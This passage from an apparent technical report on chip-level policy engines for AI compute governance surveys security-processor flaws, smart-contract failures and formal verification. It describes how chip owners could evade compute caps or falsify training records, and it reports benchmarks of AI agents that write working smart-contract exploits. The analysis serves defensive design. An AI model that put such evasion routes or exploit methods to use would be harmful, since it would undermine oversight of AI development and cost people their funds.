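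Intel's first flaw of 2017 let an outsider take over some business PCs across a network without a password, because the login check relied on a length that the visitor supplied. The second was a buffer overflow in one of the few programs in the engine that could start other programs. That program also checked their signatures, so an attacker who controlled it could run any code in the engine, even though the engine's operating system limits each program to a fixed list of hardware and system functions.

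According to a white paper by Intel (2020) on the 2019 flaw, the circuit that controls which other components can write to the engine's memory was off for several hundred microseconds after a reset. During that time, another component could tamper with the start-up code as it ran. An attacker might then obtain the engine's attestation keys, load altered firmware, or load unsigned programs into the Dynamic Application Loader, which is supposed to run only small applications that Intel has signed. That loader resembles a policy engine that runs signed bytecode, and the flaw would have let an attacker bypass the signature requirement without finding an error in the loader itself.

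The headline of TechTarget's *Intel CSME flaw deemed 'unfixable' by Positive Technologies* conflicts with Intel's account of firmware workarounds, but both are partly right. The read-only code cannot be repaired, but updated firmware can block the known routes to the flaw, provided that the owner cannot reinstall an older version. Of the eight chipset families in Intel's white paper, four have no hardware protection against reinstalling older firmware, and three have it only if the PC's manufacturer switched it on.

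Apple's Secure Enclave and Google's Titan M do much less than Intel's engine, mainly storing keys and limiting attempts to guess a passcode. Attackers first used checkm8, a flaw in Apple's start-up code, to reach the enclave's faulty circuit. Researchers at Quarkslab took control of Titan M through an error that let them write a single byte outside the intended memory.

### Forged updates for AMD processors

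AMD's processors carry out some instructions through microcode, internal steps that AMD can update to correct faults. Each update needs AMD's signature. In September 2024 Google researchers told AMD that they could forge updates for its Zen processors, and published the details in March 2025. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a message to a security mailing list, quotes their explanation.

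As with other firmware, the signature covers a short fingerprint of the file. The function that computes the fingerprint should need no secret, and nobody should be able to make two files with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, which lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them. Anyone who has the key can adjust a new file until its fingerprint matches a genuine file's. Every processor needs the key to check updates, and AMD put the same one, an example key printed in a US government standard, in many generations of processors. The Google team used it to make microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's.

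A policy engine with a weak fingerprint function would have the same problem, even under the five-of-seven rule. All five authorities sign the fingerprint of the same policy, so an owner who could write a second policy with that fingerprint could attach their genuine signatures to it.

The repair replaces the fingerprint function and updates the Platform Security Processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores start. Computer makers have to deliver the repair in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), which uses Google's name for the flaw, warns that an operating-system update alone can't complete it. Without the new BIOS, a computer can't load microcode newer than the last compatible release, from October 2025. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes researchers who use unpatched machines to run their own microcode. FlexHEG's update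 deadline is meant to keep chip owners from doing the same.

The flaw also weakens protections that AI governance might use. AMD's server processors can run a customer's software in an encrypted virtual machine that the data center's operator cannot read. AMD says forged microcode could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of that machine. Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on the virtual machine, because it holds the GPU's encryption keys and can change the GPU's configuration. The experiments in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* used an H100 attached to a processor from one of the affected AMD families.

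Petrie and Aarne think software in such a protected environment is the quickest way to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. On an unpatched AMD host, the owner might be able to falsify that record without opening the computer.

### What researchers found in Nvidia's GPUs

The firmware on Nvidia's security processors is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined the messages that the driver exchanged with them. It decoded 1,588 types of command to the GPU System Processor. The contents of each command were encrypted, but the data that tracks which commands the processor has read was not. The paper says that someone who controls the host might be able to change that data to repeat, skip or reorder commands, and it recommends encrypting the data too.

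Encryption would only partly protect a policy engine. Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from the data center's operator, and the customer's driver legitimately holds the keys. An owner who trains models in their own data center is both operator and customer, so even a correctly encrypted command could be hostile. Nvidia's protections also do not guarantee that the system will keep running, so the owner can always cut off the engine's messages, which is safe only if the chip fails closed.

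The researchers also scanned 4.2 million addresses through which the host can read the GPU's control registers. With confidential computing on, 1,042 addresses still returned a nonzero value. Nvidia has not published what all of these registers do. The researchers could not determine with certainty which processor produces the attestation report, since an Nvidia talk attributes the task to the Foundation Security Processor and Nvidia's patents attribute it to SEC2. They argue that this makes no difference to security because both are inside the trusted boundary, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to examine only the code on which attestation depends.

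In November 2025 Nvidia released fixes for fourteen flaws in the DGX Spark, according to BeyondMachines. The worst was in a firmware component called SROOT. The UAE Cyber Security Council reported that this flaw let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip and possibly run code there. The notices don't show whether data-center GPUs contain the same code.

### Do more functions mean more flaws?

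Intel lists ten uses for its engine, including copy protection for video, remote management and the TPM imitation. The 2017 paper describes the remote-management module as large and full of old code. That module contained the login flaw and another authorization flaw that a researcher had published in 2010. AMD's 2018 flaw was in its TPM imitation, and the start-up module that failed in Intel's engine was setting up a debugging feature. Three of the eleven flaws in the table were therefore in functions that a policy engine doesn't need.

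Five others involved starting the chip or checking its code, which any security processor has to do, so removing functions would not have prevented them. Intel's engine is a useful comparison because Intel wrote all of its firmware. The login flaw did not affect PCs without remote management, but the buffer overflow in the start-up module did.

The makers cannot be ranked by their number of known flaws, because a processor with few known flaws may be well built or may have had few people looking at it. Only three flaws in Intel's engine were public before researchers at Positive Technologies worked out how Intel had compressed the engine's code. They soon found another, and Intel's own review turned up more. Apple kept the enclave's firmware encrypted, and Nvidia's short notices often omit the cause of a flaw. Intel's engine and AMD's processors are also in far more computers than any AI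 accelerator, so a flaw in them earns a researcher more attention.

### Proofs, open designs and safer languages

In late 2018 Nvidia began testing SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove that a program never writes outside its memory or causes a numeric overflow. For some programs they can also prove that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools, reports that a small team converted nearly all the code in two security programs from C to SPARK in three months. By mid-2022 Nvidia had more than fifty developers trained in SPARK and was using it in parts of its read-only startup code and in the code that checks GPU firmware.

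One Nvidia engineer found that his SPARK modules compiled to almost the same machine code as their C equivalents, with no loss of speed. A manager had expected development to take twice as long but found the delay minor when teams chose small, isolated programs. These are impressions from satisfied users in a vendor's publication, and counts of flaws before and after the switch to SPARK would be better evidence.

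An attack exercise gives some independent support for Nvidia's use of SPARK. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) recounts how hackers working for Nvidia examined the company's SPARK firmware and instead found a gap in RISC-V, the open standard that defines the instructions Nvidia's newer control cores run. They exploited the gap with a fault attack. A single exercise can't show how many flaws remain, and Moy, who works for AdaCore, points out that the proofs don't detect a program that runs out of memory or misses a deadline.

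Only part of the security logic on Nvidia's control cores is formally verified, although Petrie and Aarne write that the logic appears to be. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) describes proofs for selected modules. When one of these modules calls code written in C, the tools can prove that it makes the call correctly, but engineers have to test what the C code does. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33190* (2025) describes one of the DGX Spark flaws as a write outside the intended memory. SPARK's proofs rule out such errors, so at least some of that machine's firmware probably had no proof.

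OpenTitan is an attempt to let outsiders inspect a security chip's whole design. Google and the nonprofit company lowRISC started it in 2019 and publish the chip's circuits, firmware and tests. The chip runs two copies of its processor in step so that it can detect a fault that affects only one. Factory production for Chromebooks began in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also developed Caliptra, an open security block that chip designers can include in data-center processors. Both projects are too new for a lack of serious published attacks to be strong evidence of security. A buyer also can't tell from the published design whether the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

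Caliptra's firmware is in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors without requiring a proof. The best-known results of adopting such languages come from Android, a far larger system than security firmware. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because developers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. A policy engine would be new code, so its developers could use such a language from the start. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented four of the eleven flaws in the table, those in Intel's start-up module, AMD's certificate parser, Titan M and the DGX Spark.

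### A separate processor or an existing one

Manufacturers could add a policy engine to existing chips through a firmware update, but the engine would then share a processor with code written for other purposes. If nothing separated the engine from 100,000 lines of existing firmware, and the earlier rate of 0.05 exploitable defects per thousand lines applied to all of it, the choice of policy language would hardly matter. The chance of at least one exploitable defect would be 99.4% with a 1,000-line license counter and 99.8% with a 20,000-line bytecode engine. On a dedicated processor with 10,000 lines of other firmware, the chance would be 42% with the license counter and 78% with the bytecode engine. These line counts are illustrative, and old firmware may have fewer defects per line because engineers have already fixed many of them.

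Petrie and Aarne compare several existing components that could host the engine. The last column of the table adds what each choice would bring into the trusted computing base.

| Host | What it could observe | Additional code and hardware to trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's own control processors | Nearly everything on the chip | Closed firmware that shares the processor |
| Network card | Traffic between servers; possibly the accelerator's memory | Networking firmware; the path to that memory |
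| Server control module | Power use; possibly the accelerator's memory | Remote-management firmware; readings that the owner could fake |
| Dedicated guarantee processor | Data entering and leaving the accelerator, if placed on that path | Its own firmware and encryption; the enclosure |

For a company that doesn't make accelerators, the network card is the most promising of the reused parts. It already handles the traffic of large training runs, and Amazon uses its own network cards to keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The server control module is easier to replace, but it is off the main data path and does the kind of remote management that failed in Supermicro's servers.

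A dedicated processor makes the TCB smaller only if it can work without the accelerator's firmware. If it relied on the GPU System Processor to count operations or stop the chip, Nvidia's closed code would still have to work correctly. FlexHEG plans to avoid this by placing the guarantee processor between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can block data itself. A processor plugged into a spare slot would have less control. It would have to read the accelerator's memory through other components, and a sophisticated owner might feed those components false information. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks such reads.

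Petrie and Aarne would also like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip. Even at the H100's top speed, 1/192 of a chip's work is about 10^13 operations per second. A 500 MHz processor that performs one operation per cycle is about 20,000 times too slow, so the guarantee processor would need a small accelerator. Designers could keep it separate from the code that reads policies, so that a fault in the accelerator could spoil a workload check without affecting an expiry date.

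To protect against a dishonest supplier, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If each ran an independently written 5,000-line engine with a 22% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least two had one would be about 12%. The chance would also be about 12% for flaws that wrongly block honest work, compared with 39% when two engines must agree. But all three processors could have the same flaw if their manufacturers licensed the same core or copied the same signature-checking code, just as one flaw affected many generations of AMD's processors.

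## Errors in the rules themselves: evidence from smart contracts

A policy engine can be free of bugs and run on a tamper-proof processor, yet still fail to enforce what the authorities meant, because it carries out the policy as written. If a compute cap rounds a number the wrong way, every chip that enforces it will make the same error. No programmable chip policies are known to be in service, so nobody knows how often they would contain such mistakes. The closest evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

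A smart contract can own assets and pay them out according to rules in its code. For example, it might hold two currencies and sell either for the other at a price set by a formula. Anyone can read the code, call the contract and keep what it pays. Every computer on the network has to get the same result, so the contract does exactly what its code says, and no one is there to refuse an unusual request. Its developers can't correct it after release unless they built in a way to replace it, usually with a special key.

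### The DAO and the Parity wallets

The DAO was an investment fund in the form of an Ethereum contract. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the member's balance. On Ethereum, a payment to another contract also runs that contract's code, so the recipient could request the same withdrawal again while the balance was unchanged. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

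Ethereum's virtual machine ran the fund's code correctly, and the error was in the code itself. The company Deja Vu Security had reviewed that code, and five days before the theft one of the fund's developers had publicly discussed this type of bug and said that no money was at risk. The fund's rules delayed the attacker's final withdrawal for weeks. In July most of the network adopted a changed version of Ethereum that returned the ether to investors, while a minority kept the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

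Parity Technologies supplied wallet contracts that required several signatures for each payment. The wallets relied on one shared library contract for most of their code. The library was itself a working wallet, and nobody had assigned it an owner. In November 2017 a user claimed ownership of the library and destroyed it, which froze about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million, in 587 wallets. A contributor had suggested in August that Parity assign an owner, but the company considered this a convenience and left it for a later release. Ethereum's users never adopted a 2018 proposal to restore the library, so the money is still frozen.

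### Arithmetic at Cetus and Balancer

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* attributes the loss to a faulty overflow check in a library that the contract used. To work out how much a customer had to deposit, the contract shifted a 256-bit number 64 bits to the left, which multiplies it by 2^64. Any number of 2^192 or more loses its highest bits when shifted this way. The check was meant to reject such numbers, but its limit was far too high. The contract could therefore calculate that a deposit of one unit was enough to buy an enormous share of a pool.

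Sui's language, Move, stops a program when an ordinary addition or multiplication overflows, but not when a shift does, so the library's programmers had to write that check themselves. One of Sui's developers correctly said "it's not a bug in Move", according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*.

It is less clear whether auditors had warned Cetus. Brave New Coin's *Cetus Hack* (2025) relays a claim by the security company Dedaub that the auditor OtterSec had pointed out the flaw two years earlier. According to crypto.news, Cetus replied that the theft was unrelated to the "MAX_U64" bug found in previous audits. That denial covers only one bug, so it does not fully answer Dedaub's claim. Cetus noticed the attack within 10 minutes and paused trading. The operators of the computers that approve Sui's transactions then blocked the attacker's accounts,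 which kept about $162 million from leaving the network.

Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains, converts the amounts in a pool to a common scale before it calculates prices, and converts the results back afterward. Each conversion rounds a little. An exchange should always round in its own favor, but one path through Balancer's code rounded in the trader's favor. The error was negligible in a normal trade but became large when a pool's balances were tiny. On 3 November 2025 attackers used this error to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total above $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied the code, and reports that victims recovered about $45 million.

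Trail of Bits had itself audited Balancer in 2021. OpenZeppelin had also reviewed it, but Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that it reviewed earlier versions, before the flaw entered the code. An audit covers only the version that the auditors read, so the authorities that sign chip policies would face the same problem with a policy that they revise every few months.

### Correct code with the wrong inputs

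The largest failure of contract logic in 2026 appears to be that of Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. Tectonic let people borrow against assets valued at their market price, including its own token, TONIC, which hardly anyone traded. On 30 August somebody pushed TONIC's price up about 100-fold in 20 minutes and borrowed against the tokens. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) estimates that the attacker took $75 million, about 245 times TONIC's trading volume in the previous week. Cronos later put the borrowing at $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026).

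The contract read the market price correctly, but its rule mistakenly treated that price, which a borrower could move cheaply, as a measure of value. Cronos recovered most of the money by restoring its ledger to an earlier state, which canceled nearly two hours of everyone's transactions.

A rule can also lack a comparison it needs. A bridge is a service that holds assets on one blockchain while their owner uses equivalents on another. The bridge between Verus and Ethereum lost over $11 million in 2026. Three of its checks worked, but it never checked whether the payout on Ethereum matched the original transaction, as the security company Blockaid explained in Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026). Blockaid estimates that ten lines of code would have fixed this. A compute cap that exempts evaluated models would have a similar gap if the policy checked the evaluator's signature but not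 which model the certificate described.

### Stolen keys and faulty code

Thieves take most of the money they steal from blockchains without exploiting a mistake in a contract. Three security companies have counted the losses, using somewhat different categories. Blockaid's figures come from CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026), and the others come from CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026).

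| Count | Period | Contract flaws, share of incidents | Contract flaws, share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | January–June 2026 | 59% (204 of 344) | 12% ($152 million of $1,316 million) |
| Hacken | April–June 2026 | 66% (44 of 67) | 11% ($88 million of $764 million) |
| Blockaid | January–June 2026 | Nearly 80% of 212 | At most 28% of $1.1 billion |

Expressive code therefore accounts for most of the incidents but only about a ninth of the losses on the two more precise counts. In CertiK's data, a contract flaw cost $0.7 million on average, compared with $13.5 million for a compromised wallet. The share of losses also changes a lot from year to year. Hacken attributes 26% of losses in the second quarter of 2025 to contract flaws, and the Cetus theft alone would account for most of that.

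The line between a faulty rule and a faulty operation is hard to draw in the largest cases. In April 2026 attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO by forging a message between blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) writes that KelpDAO's contracts "performed exactly as written" and blames the setup around the bridge, which Hacken describes as relying on a single validator. But accepting a message on one validator's approval is also a rule, and a poor one when $292 million is at stake. Counting KelpDAO as a contract flaw would raise that category's share of the losses CertiK reports from 12% to 34%. CertiK's categories are not entirely clear either. It names KelpDAO and Drift, an exchange that lost $285 million that month, as the main causes of the $445 million it counts as wallet losses, although the two add up to about $576 million.

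In October, thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance after apparently compromising an engineer's laptop. DefiLlama (2026) lists $8.8 billion in losses for the year to 22 November, including that theft. If contract flaws caused 12% of the other losses, they caused only about 3% of the total.

A few losses that look like contract failures came from errors in the engine. In August 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in a module that several blockchains use to run Ethereum-style contracts. Error-free contracts would not have prevented the attack. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) reports that it affected six chains and cost about $14.8 million.

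### Bitcoin Script and Ethereum's language

Bitcoin Script, the loop-free language described earlier, has had no comparable series of disasters. A script can check signatures, require a secret or wait until a date. It can't call another program, keep a balance that changes between runs or look up a market price. Tectonic's rule could not have been written in Script, and the DAO and Parity failures could not have happened in it because both depended on one program calling another.

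People have still lost money through badly written scripts. In 2011 Mt. Gox, then the largest Bitcoin exchange, sent about 2,600 bitcoins to malformed scripts whose conditions nobody can meet. A restricted language also doesn't prevent errors in the code around it. In August 2010 someone exploited an overflow in the part of Bitcoin's software that adds up payments and created about 184 billion bitcoins, which the network discarded after developers released a fix within hours. In November 2026 an attacker created 184.47 billion coins on another blockchain, DeFiChain, through an overflow in its transfer code, according to DefiLlama. Both figures are close to 2^64 of the smallest coin unit, which suggests the same kind of 64-bit mistake.

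Bitcoin's better record is partly due to how little Script does. Ethereum's contracts lend money, run exchanges and issue new currencies, and most of the contract losses described here came from those services. A Bitcoin owner who wants the same services often has to hand the coins to a company or a bridge. If thieves then steal that company's keys, the loss is counted as a key theft rather than a failure of Script. Thieves also have more to steal from contracts on Ethereum, so a simple comparison of losses can't isolate the effect of the language.

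For a chip policy, though, Script is the closer model in one respect, because deciding whether coins may move resembles deciding whether a workload may run. The cases above suggest which features cause trouble. The failures at The DAO and Parity came from calls between programs, those at Cetus and Balancer from arithmetic on large or tiny numbers, and the one at Tectonic from an outside measurement. A compute cap needs arithmetic and measurements but not calls between programs, so a restricted policy language would remove only some of these causes.

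### AI agents that look for contract flaws

AI agents have made it much cheaper to search contracts for mistakes. In 2025 Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou built an agent called A1, which reads a contract, writes an attack and tests it on a simulated copy of the blockchain. It succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts that real attackers had already exploited, and each run cost between $0.01 and $3.59.

Later that year Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent passes a test if it ends up with more money on a simulated copy of the blockchain than it started with. Ten models together solved 207 of the 405. Some models' training data might have included accounts of the thefts, so the researchers also looked at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 17. The researchers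 then had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, which could have yielded $3,694. Running GPT-5, one of the two, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit.

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), it uses 120 flaws from 40 code repositories on Code4rena, a platform for public audit contests. Depending on the task, an agent must report a repository's flaws, repair them without breaking the existing tests, or exploit them on a private copy of Ethereum. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on about 72% of the exploit tasks, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, which was six months older. In the reporting tasks, even the best agent found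 fewer than half of the known flaws, and the benchmark's designers concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck. Stronger models are now available, so these scores are probably too low for today's agents.

It is hard to tell whether such agents have already increased the number of thefts. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid verified 3.4 times as many large exploits in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. But CertiK counted 344 incidents in that half-year and 345 in the first half of 2025. In May, OpenZeppelin's founder, Manuel Aráoz, called all of these financial services unsafe, arguing in a post that defenders have to fix every bug while attackers need only one (quoted in Bitcoinist's *'All Of DeFi Unsafe,' Developer Warns As AI Agents Reshape Security Threats*, 2026).

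His argument is weaker for a chip policy, because the policy may be a few dozen lines long and signatories can spend far more than $1.22 searching it for errors before they sign. But the owner can keep searching for as long as the policy is in force, with better models each year. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that Truebit, a blockchain service, lost $26 million in January 2026 through an overflow that had been in its live contract for almost five years. CertiK found that a growing share of contract attacks target code more than a year old. Signatories would therefore have to repeat their search whenever a much stronger model came out.

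AI systems also write faulty rules. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million because code that Claude Opus 4.6 had co-written set the price of one asset far too low, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). If signatories used the same model to write and check a policy, the model might miss its own mistakes.

### Where contracts and chip policies differ

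Anyone in the world can attack a smart contract, and a successful attack pays immediately. A chip policy is exposed mainly to the owners of the chips, and an owner who evades a cap gains computing time gradually, so the authority might repair the policy before the owner has gained much. Few people would write policies, and each policy would need several signatures, so no anonymous programmer could release a careless one. These differences suggest that chip policies would fail less often than contracts do.

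On the other hand, a theft from a contract is easy to see because the money moves on a public ledger, and Cetus reacted within minutes. An owner who exploited an undercounting error in a compute cap would leave no such trace, since the chip would keep reporting that the workload was allowed. Blockchain operators have also reversed some of the worst failures by freezing accounts or restoring an old ledger. An authority can't reverse a training run, and the developer may already have copied the model elsewhere. A policy error might therefore be rarer than a contract error but go unnoticed for longer and do damage that is harder to undo.

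Requiring several signatures gives only partial protection. A group called the Security Council controlled Drift, and Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that the attacker rapidly took over the council's administrative powers, probably by deceiving people. Hacken attributes the theft to compromised signers. Similar deception could lead five of seven authorities to approve a harmful policy, which even a perfect policy engine would enforce.

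The record of smart contract failures gives only a rough idea of how often a policy would fail. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* reports Pigi Finance's estimate that attacks on the protocols themselves have cost decentralized finance 3.37% of its assets per year over five years. If a policy had a 3.37% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 16% chance of failing within five years. This conversion is crude because the estimate measures the share of assets lost rather than the share of programs that failed, and the five years appear to include the unusually bad 2022. Mitchell Amador of the security company Immunefi says in the same article that protocol security has improved dramatically since then.

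### Two errors in a compute cap

The DAO's mistake was to approve a payment before recording it. A policy that limits a cluster to 10^25 operations could make the same mistake with jobs:

```
if total + job.max_operations > 10^25: stop
allow the job
when the job ends: total = total + job.operations
```

Suppose the total is 9 × 10^24 and each job may use up to 10^24 operations, so only one more job fits under the cap. If the owner starts 50 jobs before any of them ends, the policy compares each one with the same total and allows them all. If every job uses its maximum, the cluster finishes at 5.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the cap. An honest owner could do this by accident, since data centers often run many jobs at once. Running one policy program at a time, as suggested earlier, would not help, because each check is complete before the next begins. The policy should add a job's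 maximum to the total before allowing the job, and subtract the unused part when the job ends.

A rounding error like Balancer's could occur in a policy's count of operations. Suppose a policy counts in units of 10^15 operations to keep the numbers short, and drops the remainder for each workload kernel. An H100 at top speed performs one unit in half a second. A kernel of 1.5 units would count as 1, so a run of such kernels could reach 1.5 × 10^25 operations before a cap of 10^25 stopped it. Kernels shorter than half a second would count as zero.

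Testers would probably notice a total that stayed at zero, but a total a third too low would look plausible. Always rounding up would protect the cap but penalize honest owners, because a kernel that lasts a millisecond performs about 2 × 10^12 operations and would count as 10^15, or 500 times too many. The policy should add the exact counts and round only the final total, which keeps the error below one unit for the whole run. A mathematical proof could confirm that a policy does this, if someone had first written it down as a requirement.

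## Proving the interpreter and the policies correct

Engineers can prove that an interpreter carries out every policy exactly as the policy language's specification describes. They can also prove that a particular policy has a stated property, such as never letting a cluster exceed 10^25 operations. People still have to judge whether the specification and the property express what a treaty's negotiators meant, because a proof only connects one formal statement to another.

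A proof covers every input, not only the ones tested. For large programs, engineers usually write proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), which checks every step. They can give smaller questions to an automatic solver, which needs little guidance but may run out of time.

### A kernel with 200,000 lines of proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code does only what a shorter, abstract description allows. For each operation, they showed that if the kernel's memory matches the description beforehand, it still matches afterwards. Chaining these steps together covers every possible run.

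Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and that the proof has 200,000 lines. It says the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming. The proof took about 20 of these, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

Student projects and a port to another type of processor exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

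Re-verifying a program after a change can take far more work than writing the new code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a new seL4 feature that changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on an operating system built on seL4, puts the kernel's cost at $350 per line, or about $3 million. It also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a policy engine's specification grew in proportion to its code, proving a 5,000-line rule engine would cost about $1 million on these figures, and proving a 20,000-line bytecode engine about $16 million. Simplifying the policy language would therefore reduce the cost of proofs by a larger proportion than it reduces the code.

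seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof leaves out 1,200 lines of boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly, and it assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The gap in the boot code is a concern because start-up code caused several of the security-processor flaws described earlier. The proof also assumes that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. An AI accelerator reads and writes memory directly, so engineers would have to verify its driver too or block its access in hardware. Nor is every proof available for every processor, as seL4 notes in its overview of the proofs.

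### Verified interpreters and compilers

A policy interpreter has less code to verify than a kernel, and researchers have already verified an interpreter for eBPF bytecode. In 2022 Shenghao Yuan and colleagues published CertrBPF, an interpreter for the tiny processors in connected devices, which often lack hardware to protect one program's memory from another. They wrote the interpreter as a mathematical function in Coq, derived C code from it, and proved that no bytecode program can reach memory outside its permitted regions. The interpreter checks each memory access while the program runs, as suggested earlier for policy engines, and the proof shows that an interpreter can do this without missing any.

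A compiler is harder to verify because it produces new machine code for every program. Luke Nelson and colleagues built Jitterbug to check the compilers that translate eBPF bytecode inside Linux. For each type of bytecode instruction, an automatic solver confirms that the generated machine code has the same effect. In 2020 they reported finding 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing compilers and building a new verified compiler for one kind of RISC-V processor. Linux adopted the fixes and the new compiler. A similar proof could make a compiler acceptable for long policies, which an interpreter would run too slowly according to the earlier estimates.

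Amazon's developers took a less laborious approach with Cedar, the loop-free language for access rules mentioned earlier. They wrote a compact model of the authorization engine in Lean and proved properties of the model, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. The production engine is a separate program, written in Rust for speed. The developers run both programs on large numbers of random policies and requests and investigate any difference. The team reported finding four bugs through the proofs and 21 more through random testing. Testing can miss a rare disagreement, so the proofs give less assurance about the production engine than seL4's proof gives about its C code. But signatories to a chip agreement could run the verified model on their own computers and test each manufacturer's engine against it.

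### Comparing two versions of a rule

Even a correct interpreter will enforce a badly written policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a tool called Zelkova to find mistakes in the rules its customers write about who may read their data. An AWS policy contains statements that allow or deny certain actions by certain people. Zelkova turns the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits, which are those that match at least one "allow" statement and no "deny" statement. To compare two policies, a solver searches for a request that the first permits and the second forbids. If it proves that none exists, the first policy is at least as strict as the second. AWS uses such comparisons to warn customers whose stored files are open to the public, and in 2022 it reported running about a billion solver queries a day.

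The same method would work on the rule that limits licenses to 90 days and unregistered clusters to 1,024 chips. Suppose the signatories approved version A, and a drafter later moves one pair of parentheses while tidying the text:

```
A:  allow if license.age_days <= 90
         and (cluster.chips <= 1024 or run.registered)

B:  allow if (license.age_days <= 90 and cluster.chips <= 1024)
         or run.registered
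```

To check whether B is looser than A, the solver searches for values that make B true and A false. B is true if the license is at most 90 days old and the cluster has at most 1,024 chips, but then A is true as well. B is also true if the run is registered, and then A is false only when the license is older than 90 days. The solver would therefore return an example such as a registered run with a 91-day-old license. Under B, the owner of a registered run would never need to renew a license.

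The signatories should also check whether A permits anything that B forbids. A permits a run only if the license is valid and either the cluster is small or the run is registered. B permits the run in both cases, so no counterexample exists. The two checks together show that B permits everything A does, plus registered runs with expired licenses.

Both versions depend only on whether the license is current, whether the cluster is small and whether the run is registered, so the solver doesn't need to try every possible age and cluster size. These three facts have eight combinations, and the versions differ in two of them.

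Some features of a policy language make such comparisons much harder:

| Feature | Effect on comparing two policies |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with fixed numbers, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Always possible; fast for short rules |
| Sums of measurements | Always possible; usually fast |
| One measurement multiplied by another | Undecidable for unlimited whole numbers; often slow for 64-bit numbers |
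| Text with wildcards | Possible, but sometimes slow |
| Loops with a fixed limit | Possible in principle; a solver may have to copy the loop body for every round |
| Loops without a limit | Undecidable in general |
| Totals kept from one evaluation to the next | The solver must consider sequences of decisions as well as single ones |

Suppose the drafter replaced both limits with a cap of 92,160 chip-days (1,024 chips times 90 days), calculated by multiplying the cluster's size by the license's age. The new rule would let 9,216 unregistered chips run for ten days, even though it looks equivalent to the old limits. A solver could find that example quickly. Proving that a more complicated formula has no such loophole could take a very long time, because the solver may have to reason about the multiplication bit by bit, including products too large for 64 bits.

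Comparisons of this kind also work on real programs with loops and stored data. Dasu and colleagues used AI models to translate 115 eBPF programs from C to Rust, then used a solver to look for differences in behavior. The solver confirmed 109 translations as equivalent and three in part, and the other three were too complex to analyze. The system had no description of each program's purpose, so a difference alone could not show whether the translation was wrong or the original had a bug. Signatories comparing policies face the same problem. A solver can show that versions A and B treat expired licenses differently, but someone has to know which treatment the treaty requires.

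### Policies that carry their own proofs

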